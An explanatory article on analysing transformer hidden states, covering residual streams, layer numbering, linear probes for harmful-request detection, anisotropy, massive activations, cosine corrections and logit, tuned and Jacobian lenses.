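# Reading a transformer's hidden states at a chosen layer and token position

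## What a hidden state is and how it is analysed

A transformer is the kind of neural network used in almost all current large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. To do this, it computes a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for every token at every layer. Researchers call each vector a hidden state or an activation. Training shapes these vectors and no programmer assigns them a meaning, so researchers need experiments to find out what information they contain.

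Hidden states are of practical interest for AI safety because they may separate harmful requests from harmless ones, or false statements from true ones, even when the model's reply gives no sign of the difference. The model computes these vectors anyway, so a detector that reads them adds little computation, and at the end of a prompt it can return a result before the reply begins. The detector needs access to the model's internals as it runs, which outsiders have only if the developer publishes the weights. Its builder must also choose which layer and token to read, and either choice can change the result.

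### One prompt, from tokens to a prediction

Suppose a user types "How do I kill the lights?" to a chat model. Software wraps the request in a chat template, whose fixed marker tokens separate system, user and assistant text. A tokenizer then splits the result into tokens. Templates and tokenizers differ between models. The table shows a simple case with one token per word, a template that ends with two markers, and a reply that begins "Flip the switch".

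| Token position | Token | Name of the position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | marker that opens the user's turn | |
| 2–7 | How, do, I, kill, the, lights | instruction tokens |
| 8 | ? | last instruction token |
| 9 | marker that ends the user's turn | post-instruction token |
| 10 | marker that opens the assistant's turn | post-instruction token and last prompt token |
| 11 onward | Flip, the, switch | response tokens |

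The model looks up each token in an embedding table, which holds one learned vector for every entry in the vocabulary. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, put the length of these vectors at hundreds of coordinates in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The embedding is the starting value of the hidden state at its position. The model then applies its layers, also called blocks, one after another, and every layer does two things. Attention comes first: at each position it gives a weight to that position and every earlier one, and adds up information from their states in proportion to the weights. Then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network, transforms each position's vector without looking at the others. The layer adds both results to the vector it received. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025),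 in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write the update in essentially this form:

h(l, t) = h(l − 1, t) + a(l, t) + m(l, t)

Here h(l, t) is the hidden state at token position t after layer l, a(l, t) is what attention adds there, and m(l, t) is what the MLP adds. Because the MLP runs second, its output already depends on what attention has just brought in. Unrolling the equation down to the embedding gives

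h(l, t) = h(0, t) + a(1, t) + m(1, t) + … + a(l, t) + m(l, t)

so a hidden state is a sum, with one term for the token itself and two for every layer so far. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream and compare it to a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and the layers exchange information through it. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum until some later layer adds its negative, and they saw hints that certain MLP neurons and attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) do this kind of clearing.

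The residual stream has no privileged coordinates. Rotating the whole space, and the model's matrices to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so there is no reason to expect a single coordinate, such as coordinate 512, to stand for a concept like harm. It makes more sense to look for a direction, which is a particular weighted sum of all the coordinates, and most methods for reading hidden states do this.

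After the last layer, a final matrix called the unembedding turns the state into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The state at position 10 is used to predict the token at position 11. If the model samples "Flip", it appends that token, computes that token's hidden states at every layer, and then predicts the token at position 12. Response tokens therefore have hidden states, just as prompt tokens do.

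A transformer with no layers would pass each embedding straight to the unembedding. Elhage and colleagues show that such a model can learn only which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". At layer 0, the vector for the last prompt token contains nothing about the content of the request, because that token is the same template marker whatever the user wrote. Attention has to bring that content in from earlier positions, over one or more layers.

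### What a state depends on and what it serves

Attention in these models covers only the current and earlier tokens, so the hidden state at position t depends only on tokens 1 to t. In the example, the state at position 5 ("kill") is the same whether "the lights" or "my neighbour" comes next, so no classifier could use it to tell the two requests apart. Position 8 is the earliest at which the state can reflect the full request. The state at the last prompt token can also reflect the full request, and Zhao and colleagues note that the two positions differ only in whether the model has also processed the template markers.

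A hidden state feeds the prediction of the next token, and later positions draw on it through attention. A model might therefore compute some things at one position only because they are useful at later ones. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguished two possibilities. In "pre-caching", the model computes features that are useless for the present prediction because they will help later. In "breadcrumbs", the features that help with the present prediction also happen to help later. To separate the two, they trained "myopic" models, in which no training signal passes from errors at later positions back to the states at earlier positions, and compared them with ordinary models.

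In their artificial task, each position receives a random number x. The correct output is usually x, but with some probability it is the sum of sin(10x) over the ten preceding positions. An ordinary two-layer transformer learned to compute sin(10x) at each position in its first layer, although that position did not need the value. Even when the sum was the right answer only 1% of the time, the ordinary model had a normalised error of 0.096, against 1.10 for the myopic one and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero. The effect was weaker in natural text. Models the size of GPT-2 (2019) showed little pre-caching, but it was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information the states computed over a prefix contain about the final-layer states at tokens the model generates afterwards. The information mainly concerned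 the next few tokens, though on path-finding puzzles there were also signs of plans for positions further on.

The hidden state at the last prompt token can contain information about a reply the model has not yet written, as well as a summary of the request. A detector that uses a probe at that position might pick up either.

### Layer numbers and normalisation

Layer numbers can be ambiguous. In the equation above, layer 0 is the embedding and layers 1 to L are the outputs of the L blocks. *Formulation*, a set of course notes on transformer notation (Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii, 2024), follows the same convention. So does Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many researchers use. According to the *Transformers documentation*, the list of hidden states has one entry for the embedding output plus one for each layer, so a model with 32 layers returns 33 vectors per token position. Entry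 0 is the embedding, and entry 13 is the output of the thirteenth block. But code usually keeps the blocks in a list that also starts from zero, so block 13 is the fourteenth block and its output is in entry 14. A paper that reports a result "at layer 13" may therefore mean entry 13 or entry 14. The error is often small in the middle of a deep network, where adjacent states differ by a single layer's additions, but it is serious at the bottom, because entry 0 at the last prompt token contains no information about the request's content.

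Papers also often leave out whether the state was read before or after normalisation. Most current models rescale a copy of the state before it enters attention, the MLP and the unembedding, leaving the residual stream itself unscaled. The usual operation divides the vector by a measure of its overall size (some versions first subtract the mean of the coordinates) and multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. A state read before normalisation is the running sum in the equation, while one read afterwards is what the next component receives.

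Elhage and colleagues leave normalisation out of their analysis because, up to a variable scaling, it can be folded into the neighbouring weights. That is reasonable for understanding what the model computes, but a detector with a fixed threshold depends on the scaling. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, measured distances between the states of different prompts in Llama 3 and Qwen models. The distances tended to grow with depth because the vectors get longer, and they stayed roughly level after he rescaled each layer. A threshold that works at layer 10 may therefore not work at layer 25. Some methods avoid this problem by using cosine similarity, which compares only the angle between two vectors. The top entry in the list of hidden states is also worth checking, because several implementations store it after the final normalisation and all the others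 before.

### From labelled texts to a detector

In the basic procedure, a researcher collects texts that have some property and texts that lack it, runs the model on each, and saves the hidden state at one chosen layer and token position. The researcher then fits a direction or a classifier on part of this collection and tests it on the rest, the held-out part.

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, gave Llama3-8B, an open-weight model, questions with a passage that either supported or contradicted the answer it gave from memory. They saved the state at the final position, because the last-layer state there is used to predict the first token of the answer, and trained one classifier per layer to distinguish the two kinds of prompt. Classifiers for early layers did no better than chance, while the best, around the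 fourteenth layer, reached about 90% accuracy. Using only the contradictory passages, they then tested whether they could predict from the state if the answer would follow the passage or the model's memory. Scores on this task peaked slightly later, at the sixteenth layer. The labels in the first test describe the input, while those in the second describe what the model does next. Researchers studying harmful requests can likewise label a request by whether it is harmful or by whether the model refuses it.

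There are two common ways to get from labelled states to a score. The difference in means takes the average state of one class, subtracts the average of the other, and uses the result v as a direction. The score of a new state h is the dot product v · h: multiply matching coordinates and add up. A logistic probe also computes a weighted sum, but it learns the weights w, usually with a constant b, by minimising its errors on the training texts, and converts the sum into a probability:

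P(positive | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Both are linear probes. The difference in means ignores how the states scatter around their averages, so it may perform worse when they scatter widely along v. The logistic probe takes this scatter into account, but it can also fit chance patterns in the training set.

If hidden states have d coordinates, a linear probe with a constant term can split up to d + 1 of them in general position according to any labels, even random ones. States in Llama3-8B have 4,096 coordinates, so a probe fitted to a thousand such states can reach perfect accuracy on its training texts even if the states carry no information about the labels. Only accuracy on held-out texts counts as evidence, and even that can mislead if the two classes differ in some other way. For example, harmful requests usually come from one public collection and harmless requests from another,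 so a probe may learn to distinguish the collections by their typical length or phrasing.

Suppose hidden states have only two coordinates, two harmful requests have the states (3, 1) and (5, 1), and two harmless requests have (1, 1) and (1, 3). The class means are (4, 1) and (1, 2), and the difference in means is v = (3, −1). A state's score is its dot product with v, so the harmful mean scores 3 × 4 − 1 = 11 and the harmless mean scores 3 × 1 − 2 = 1. The threshold halfway between them is 6. A new state (4, 2) scores 3 × 4 − 2 = 10, so the detector classes the request as harmful because its score is above the threshold.

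Now let three more held-out states join it.

| Held-out state | True class | Score | Result at threshold 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2) | harmful | 10 | flagged |
| (2, 1) | harmful | 5 | missed |
| (3, 2) | harmless | 7 | flagged wrongly |
| (1, 2) | harmless | 1 | passed |

The false-positive rate, the share of harmless examples that the detector flags, is one in two. Raising the threshold to 8 would bring it to zero, and the detector would still catch one of the two harmful requests. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to a perfect ranking. The example has four pairs of a harmful and a harmless state. The harmful state scores higher in three of them and lower in the fourth (5 against 7), so the AUROC is 0.75.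 A detector with an excellent AUROC can still flag far too many harmless requests if its threshold is too low.

Researchers can also use the direction v to intervene on the model. In steering, they add a multiple of v to the hidden states during a run, let the remaining layers compute as usual, and check whether the output changes. Adding v to the harmless state (1, 1) gives (4, 0), which scores 12, so the detector now flags it. Only running the experiment can show whether the model also starts to refuse a harmless request.

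### Present, readable, used

Three claims about a property and a hidden state need different evidence: that the information is present in the vector, that a simple probe can read it, and that the model uses it. Saying that the model "represents" or "knows" the property because a probe succeeded conflates these claims.

It takes very little for a hidden state to contain information about its prompt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that under fairly ordinary conditions, with probability one over the random starting weights, different prompts always produce different final-layer states at their last token. The theorem applies to decoder-only transformers, in which each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens, with at least one attention head per block, a finite vocabulary and a finite maximum text length. The components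 must be real-analytic, which roughly means smooth enough to equal a power series around every point, as common activation functions such as GELU are. The starting weights must come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and training must consist of finitely many gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The proof treats the distance between the final states of two fixed prompts as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw of weights has zero probability of hitting. Some weights keep the two prompts apart, so the distance is not zero everywhere. Because there are only finitely many pairs of prompts, the weights that give at least one pair the same final state also form a set of measure zero. A gradient step can stretch and bend the space of weights, but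 it cannot map a region with positive volume into such a set, so different prompts still have different final states after training.

Tests on real models agree with the theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two alike. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair at the final layer was 0.620 apart, and their threshold for a collision was one millionth. They also recovered prompts from hidden states. Their algorithm works from left to right, trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the state there. It made no errors on 100 prompts of 20 tokens in GPT-2 Small, but it needs the states at every position. Recovery from the last state alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

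Recovering the input text takes substantial computation even when all the hidden states are available. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a different search on GPT-2 and recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly. Allowing more steps and more candidates raised this to 97.5%, at about 27 seconds per token. Most failures involved common function words.

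The guarantee applies to an idealised model with real-valued arithmetic. Von Strauss notes that the proof does not cover clipping or low-precision updates during training. In his tests, he found no collisions at full precision or with hidden states rounded to 8 bits. With 4 bits, he found a small number, mostly in deeper layers.

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, missing information is not the reason. By the same reasoning, a successful probe adds little to what we already know about which information is present. If the last state identifies the prompt, it determines every property of the prompt, including whether the request is harmful and whether its number of letters is prime. The theorem also holds at initialisation, so even in an untrained network with random weights, the last-token state determines whether the request is harmful.

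Readability is a stronger claim, and its strength depends on the probe. A powerful enough classifier could in principle reconstruct the text from the state and judge the text itself, so its success would reflect its own abilities. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work for this warning, and other work for the view that probe scores mean little without a sensible baseline. They guarded against the problem in their artificial task by choosing sin(10x), whose correlation with x is so close to zero that a linear probe cannot compute it from x. The embedding-layer state correlated only with x, and sin(10x) appeared after the first layer, so the model had computed it. Natural text rarely allows such a clean separation. The usual substitutes are to keep the probe linear and to run the same probe on layer 0 or on an untrained copy of the model.

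A model may also carry readable information that it never uses. In the same two-layer transformer, sin(10x) for the current position remained in the residual stream after the second and last layer. The output at that position did not need it, and there was no later layer in which another position could have read it. A linear probe at that point would have found it easily, but the probe's score would not have been evidence that the model used it.

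Showing that a model uses the information in a hidden state requires an intervention. The most common is steering, which adds a vector to the hidden state. In their work on harmfulness and refusal, Zhao and colleagues treat a change in the model's answers under steering as causal evidence that a direction represents the concept they assign to it. This is much stronger evidence than a probe score, but a large vector can produce a state that no actual text would produce, and the model's behaviour in that state may be weak evidence of how it handles ordinary prompts.

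## Comparing hidden states by the angle between them

A researcher who wants to know whether a model treats two words or texts alike can compare their hidden states directly, without fitting a classifier. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In real models, the hidden states of unrelated words often have a cosine as high as 0.9, whereas it would be near 0 if hidden states pointed in all directions equally.

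### How similar unrelated words are

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured how much a word's vector depends on the sentence around it, for the recurrent network ELMo and two early transformers, BERT and GPT-2. Ethayarajh took sentences from public test sets in which the same words recur in different contexts, and left out words with fewer than five contexts. For each word and layer, the paper averaged the cosine between the word's vectors over all pairs of its occurrences and called the result self-similarity, which would be 1 if the layer ignored context.

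Ethayarajh also measured the average cosine between randomly chosen words, using a sample of 1,000 vectors per layer. The average was above zero in every layer except ELMo's input layer. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 at layer 12. This is called anisotropy, meaning that the vectors occupy a narrow cone instead of spreading evenly in all directions.

Anisotropy makes a raw cosine hard to interpret. Suppose a word has a self-similarity of 0.95. If the average cosine between random words is 0, context hardly affects the word's vector, but if that average is 0.99, the word's occurrences are less alike than random words are. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the average cosine between random words in each layer from that layer's scores. After this adjustment, self-similarity fell with depth in all three models and was close to zero in GPT-2's last layer.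 Ethayarajh concluded that upper layers produce more context-specific vectors.

Anisotropy is just as strong in recent models. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) measured 21 models with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. The average cosine between random states rose above 0.85 in the middle layers of every model and reached 0.99 in Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B. It dropped sharply over the last two layers in four of the five model families, so GPT-2's peak at the top is not a general rule. A high average cosine does not imply a weak model, since the Qwen3 and SmolLM3 families were also the best at transferring skills learned in English to other languages.

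### A few coordinates produce most of the similarity

The dot product is a sum over coordinates, so a cosine also splits into one contribution per coordinate:

contribution of coordinate i = uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, averaged these contributions over 500,000 random token pairs from Wikipedia. They used GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, all with 768 coordinates per state. They then deleted the coordinates that contributed most, recomputed the cosines, and measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the new ones explained. The table gives their results for the last layer.

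| Model | Average cosine of random pairs | Share from the largest coordinate | Variation explained without the top coordinate | Variation explained without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.885 | 76% | 82% | 23% |
| BERT | 0.370 | 69% | 21% | 21% |
| RoBERTa | 0.745 | 66% | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet | 0.884 | 97% | 3% | 2% |

A large but nearly constant coordinate distorts cosines by pushing them all towards 1, but the other coordinates still determine which pairs are most similar. GPT-2's largest coordinate mostly had this effect, since removing it changed the ordering little. If a large coordinate also varies a lot, it determines the ordering itself. In XLNet, a single coordinate with a mean of 180 did this, while the others averaged close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.77.

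These coordinates affected the models' output much less than they affected the cosine. When Timkey and van Schijndel set them to zero in the last layer of GPT-2 and XLNet, the predictions hardly changed. Deleting the top five from the comparison brought the average cosine of random pairs to 0.25 or less in every layer of every model, and occurrences of the same word then stayed clearly more alike than random words at all depths. A few coordinates therefore caused much of the decline that Ethayarajh reported, and subtracting a random-pair average had not corrected for them.

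A large constant offset shared by all states pushes their cosines toward 1. For example, the states (100, 1, 0, 0) and (100, 0, 1, 0) have a dot product of 10,000 and squared lengths of 10,001, so their cosine is 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999. If the average state in the corpus is (100, 0, 0, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), whose cosine is 0. A third state, (100, −1, 0, 0), has a cosine of about 0.9998 with the first before subtraction and −1 after it. The raw cosines of the unrelated pair and the opposite pair therefore differ by only about 0.0001.

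Training can make single coordinates stand out even though a transformer's architecture favours none of them, in the sense that rotating the whole space would leave its behaviour unchanged. Adam, the usual training algorithm, sets a separate step size for every weight, so its steps depend on the choice of coordinates. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites an experiment by Park and colleagues, who replaced Adam with an algorithm meant to avoid this dependence and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model without the usual outliers.

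### Massive activations at the first token

Some values are larger still, but only at a few token positions. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found values of up to 2,622 in a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, where the median magnitude was about 0.2. A short text had at most four such values out of roughly 40,000. They were always in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or newline. They appeared abruptly at layer 2 and stayed nearly constant until layer 30 of 32. In LLaMA2-13B they appeared only at the first token, while in Mixtral-8x7B they also appeared at other delimiters and at words such as "and" and "of".

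The model depends on these four values, but they act as constants. Setting them to zero at layer 2 cut average accuracy on five benchmarks from 69% to 37%, but setting them to their averages left it unchanged.

Massive activations are distinct from coordinates that are large at most tokens, and the two sets did not overlap in the two LLaMA2 models. First tokens are too rare in long texts to explain a high average cosine between random pairs of tokens. Timkey and van Schijndel found that in layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of first tokens had an average cosine above 0.99, but pairs of tokens at other positions still averaged 0.62.

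The pattern persists in newer models. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, placed each vocabulary item first in the input of seven Llama and Qwen models. Over 98% of items developed massive activations there, including 99.93% in Qwen3-8B. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every prompt. This map moves almost any token towards one particular direction, which an early MLP then amplifies greatly. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced the trigger for this amplification to a single coordinate in that MLP's input. In Qwen3-8B, layer 7 of 36 adds the massive activations and the last two layers cancel them. Between the layers that add and cancel these activations, the affected tokens' hidden states point in nearly the same direction,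 with cosines approaching 1 in Llama 2 7B.

Researchers disagree about how many tokens have the large values. Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe them as limited to a few tokens, whereas *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports them at every token in Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3 and Pythia models. The second paper's count may also include coordinates that are large at every token. Either way, it is sensible to check the model being studied before relying on a rule about which tokens to drop.

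The cosine is also unusable if a coordinate of the hidden state overflows its number format and becomes infinite. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that this happened to activations in Gemma 3 with the 16-bit format float16, whose largest finite value is about 65,000.

### Corrections and what they can destroy

Centring, the correction in the example above, subtracts the corpus mean from every state. Timkey and van Schijndel tested it by checking whether cosines between words matched human ratings of similarity in four datasets. Centring improved the match in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the large coordinates also vary widely. It may make little difference when only the ordering of similarities counts. Holmström and colleagues used a score based on each state's nearest neighbours, and centring changed it by only 0.003 on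 average.

Centring can remove the property under study. If every text in the corpus is a harmful request, the mean includes whatever harmful requests have in common, so subtracting the mean removes it. Centring can also make similar classes look opposed. With two classes of equal size, the centred class means are always exact opposites, however close together the classes were. In the earlier example, the harmful and harmless means were (4, 1) and (1, 2), with an overall mean of (2.5, 1.5). Centring turns them into (1.5, −0.5) and (−1.5, 0.5), whose cosine is −1. The difference in means avoids both problems if the same vector is subtracted from both classes, because that vector cancels out.

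Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. Suppose two centred states are (10, 1, 0, 0) and (−10, 1, 0, 0). They agree on the second coordinate, but the first dominates, so their cosine is −0.98. If the standard deviations are 10 for the first coordinate and 1 for the others, standardising gives (1, 1, 0, 0) and (−1, 1, 0, 0), with a cosine of 0. Standardising was the most successful correction in Timkey and van Schijndel's tests, improving agreement with human ratings everywhere except in BERT's early layers. With raw cosines, the last layers had seemed to lose information about word meaning, but after standardising they matched human ratings about as well as the middle layers. A layer chosen by raw cosine may therefore be the wrong one.

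The drawback of rescaling is that it gives every coordinate equal influence, including those that contain mostly noise, and shrinks large coordinates that carry a useful signal. For example, *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) reports that a simple threshold on BERT's fifth-largest outlier coordinate performed only 0.56% worse than the full vector on QNLI, a task about whether a sentence answers a question. A linear probe can undo the rescaling by adjusting its weights, but it can't recover coordinates that a researcher has deleted.

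Excluding the first token loses no information about the request if every prompt begins with the same template marker, since the state there cannot depend on the request. Without a template, it discards a real word. It also leaves other affected tokens in place. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) examined models that replace some ordinary attention layers with a kind that needs less computation. In these models, newlines, commas and words such as "the" were among the tokens that attracted unusually large shares of attention, a pattern that often accompanies massive activations. Chat templates often contain newlines, so a useful check before reading a post-instruction token is to compare the length of its state with those at neighbouring positions.

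A random-pair baseline changes no vectors, so it destroys nothing, but it leaves very little room above the baseline. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found baselines above 0.90 in several Qwen models. It subtracted the baseline μ for each model and layer and used 1 − μ as the scale, which amounts to

adjusted cosine = (cosine − μ) / (1 − μ)

With a baseline of 0.99, the adjustment turns a raw cosine of 0.995 into 0.5. This makes layers and models easier to compare, but it doesn't change how pairs rank within a layer, so any distortion of that ranking by a coordinate remains.

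Dividing the length of the mean vector by the average length of the individual vectors, as *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) does, shows in advance whether centring will make much difference. A ratio near 1 means that one shared vector dominates. In the four-coordinate example, the mean has length 100 and the first two states each have length 100.005, so the ratio is above 0.9999.

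### What a PCA plot can show

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of centred states varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. A PCA plot shows where each state falls along the first two of these directions.

PCA does not use class labels, so it is far less prone than a probe with thousands of weights to fitting chance patterns in them. If two classes form separate clusters in the plot, their states differ along a direction of high variance. But as with a probe, the cause may be a difference between the texts other than their class. This also applies to the clusters of harmful and harmless requests in a later section.

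Classes that overlap in the plot may still be easy to tell apart. Holmström and colleagues trained linear classifiers to recognise which of ten languages a state came from. In the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, the two principal components that a standard PCA plot would show held at least 98% of the variance, but a classifier restricted to them did no better than chance. A classifier that used only the remaining directions, which held at most 2% of the variance, was 96–99% accurate.

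Massive activations may explain some results of this kind. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proved that when the first token's state is much longer than the others, a single direction must dominate the set of states. In six models, the length of the first token's state increased by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in the early layers. If a plot includes first tokens, its main axis may mostly separate them from the other tokens.

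A feature with high variance is not necessarily important to the model. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a small network trained on two independent tasks, one with an easy linear feature of the input and one with a harder nonlinear feature. The features had similar roles in the network's computation, but the easy one accounted for much more of the variance.

### Why a direction can change between layers

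All layers write to the same residual stream, so a researcher can compute the cosine between a direction from layer 10 and one from layer 20. The cosine between directions from two separately trained models would be meaningless, because the models' coordinates are unrelated.

The difference in means follows the same running sum as the hidden state. If v(l) is the difference between two classes after layer l, then

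v(l) = v(l − 1) + Δa(l) + Δm(l)

where Δa(l) and Δm(l) are the class differences in what attention and the MLP add. The direction stays fixed only if these additions are zero or lie along it. If v(l − 1) is (1, 0) and the next layer adds (0, 2), the new difference is (1, 2), and its cosine with the old one is 0.45. The old direction still separates the class means, but it captures less than half the length of the new difference.

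Measured directions often turn about this quickly. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compared steering directions for the same concept at different depths in four models of 28 to 34 layers. The absolute cosine was about 0.5 for layers two apart and close to the random level for layers eight apart. One direction, for a risk-taking persona, still had a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 for layers 14 to 16 apart. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) tracked each concept's difference in means across the range of layers where the concept becomes separable. The cosine between the first and last layers of that range averaged 0.285. Some of this change may be noise, since the directions are less settled at the start of the range.

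The cosine expected by chance is much lower for directions than for hidden states. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses the standard result that the cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. For the models in that paper, which have 2,560 to 4,096 coordinates, the standard deviation is between 0.016 and 0.020. But this result assumes all directions are equally likely. When a few coordinates hold most of the variance, differences between randomly labelled groups of texts tend to lie along those coordinates, so directions computed from shuffled labels are a stricter baseline.

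The same paper has a counterexample to rapid rotation. In Gemma-3 12B, steering vectors for three kinds of cue in the prompt had pairwise cosines of 0.49 to 0.82, although they came from layers as far apart as 12 and 41. The vectors were also moderately aligned in Qwen-3.5 9B, with cosines of 0.30 to 0.64. Steering with them did not affect that model's behaviour, so similar directions need not have similar effects.

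Steering vectors can also have similar effects without pointing in similar directions. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained a steering vector at each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Except for the last layer's vector, they all shifted the final hidden state in similar ways, with cosines of at least 0.75 between the shifts. But the effects of earlier vectors did not simply turn into the later vectors as they passed through the layers, and the paper concludes that steering at different layers relies on different mechanisms. A single vector can work at several layers. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) took a vector from layer 28 of Gemma-2-9B and added it at earlier layers, where it steered the model about as strongly. The residual stream can carry an added vector forward to the layers that use it.

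Before reusing a probe at another layer, a researcher should test it on held-out states from that layer and set a new threshold. To summarize several layers, the researcher should compute cosines within each layer and then average them, because averaging the vectors first mixes directions that may be nearly perpendicular. The researcher can also estimate how the model transforms a state between layers, as the Jacobian lens does to translate hidden states into words.

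## Translating one hidden state into words at every layer

A transformer turns its last hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Doing something similar with a state from an earlier layer produces a ranked list of words that may show what the state contains. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) applied one such method, the Jacobian lens, to Claude models from Anthropic in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One prompt told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to "Count to five and introspect deeply". The model counted to five, and the lens produced a list of words for each token position at a range of layers.

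| Part of the network | Tokens near the top of the lists |
|---|---|
| Roughly the first third of the layers | mostly noise |
| Middle layers | words for counting, "halfway", "done", "thoughts", "AI", "claude", "consciousness" |
| Last few layers | the next token of the reply |

"Halfway" and "done" appear in neither the prompt nor the reply. Gurnee and colleagues interpret them as signs that the model tracks its progress through the count. Judging that interpretation requires knowing how the lens produces its lists and what happens to the model's answers when researchers change the hidden states they come from.

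### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The simplest method of this kind is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It applies the model's final normalisation and its unembedding matrix W directly to a hidden state h from any layer:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W norm(h))

The logit lens shows the prediction the model would make if all the later layers added nothing to the residual stream. Near the top of the network, they add almost nothing. Further down, the logit lens becomes unreliable, because the directions that represent the same information change between layers and W fits only the last layer. *J-Space* (2026), a community article on the Hugging Face website, shows this in the open model Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the logit lens gave generic continuations such as "been" and "not" in the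 lower layers shown. "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

The tuned lens (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) adds a correction for each layer, a matrix A(l) and a constant vector b(l):

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W norm(A(l) h + b(l)))

Training adjusts A(l) and b(l) until the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This is a poor target for finding intermediate steps, because the trained correction can use early clues to predict the answer before the model has computed it. On one prompt, Sonnet 4.5 had to identify the planet Mars to answer "red". Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way up the network, whereas the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". In the early layers, A(l) was almost the identity matrix, and nearly all the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens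 came from b(l), which is the same for every input.

### How the Jacobian lens works

The Jacobian lens also uses one matrix per layer, but it measures this matrix from the model's own behaviour. A small change to a hidden state changes the final-layer states at the same position and at later ones. For very small changes the relationship is linear, and a matrix called the Jacobian describes it: the entry in row i and column j is the change in coordinate i of the final state per unit of change in coordinate j of the earlier state. The lens averages these matrices:

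J(l) = E[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)]

The average runs over a corpus of texts, over every source position t, and over every target position t′ from t onwards. The readout is then

lens(h) = softmax(W norm(J(l) h))

If J(l) is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, similar to pretraining data. The computation has five steps.

1. Run the model on one text and save the hidden states at every layer and position.
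2. Pick one coordinate of the final state and add up its values over all positions in the text.
3. Use backpropagation, the algorithm that computes derivatives during training, to find how this sum depends on each saved state. A state cannot affect earlier positions, so only its own position and later ones contribute.
4. Average the result over source positions. This gives one row of the text's matrix for every layer at once. Repeat for the other coordinates.
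5. Average the matrices over all the texts.

Step 2 sums over the target positions, whereas the formula averages over them. With 128 tokens per text, summing makes the matrix's entries 64.5 times larger, but normalisation removes the difference. A model with 4,096 coordinates needs 4,096 backward passes per text, which takes a lot of compute, but once the matrices exist, reading a state takes only one matrix multiplication and the usual unembedding. For Sonnet 4.5, the target was the output of the second-to-last layer, because including the last layer sometimes made the lists noisier.

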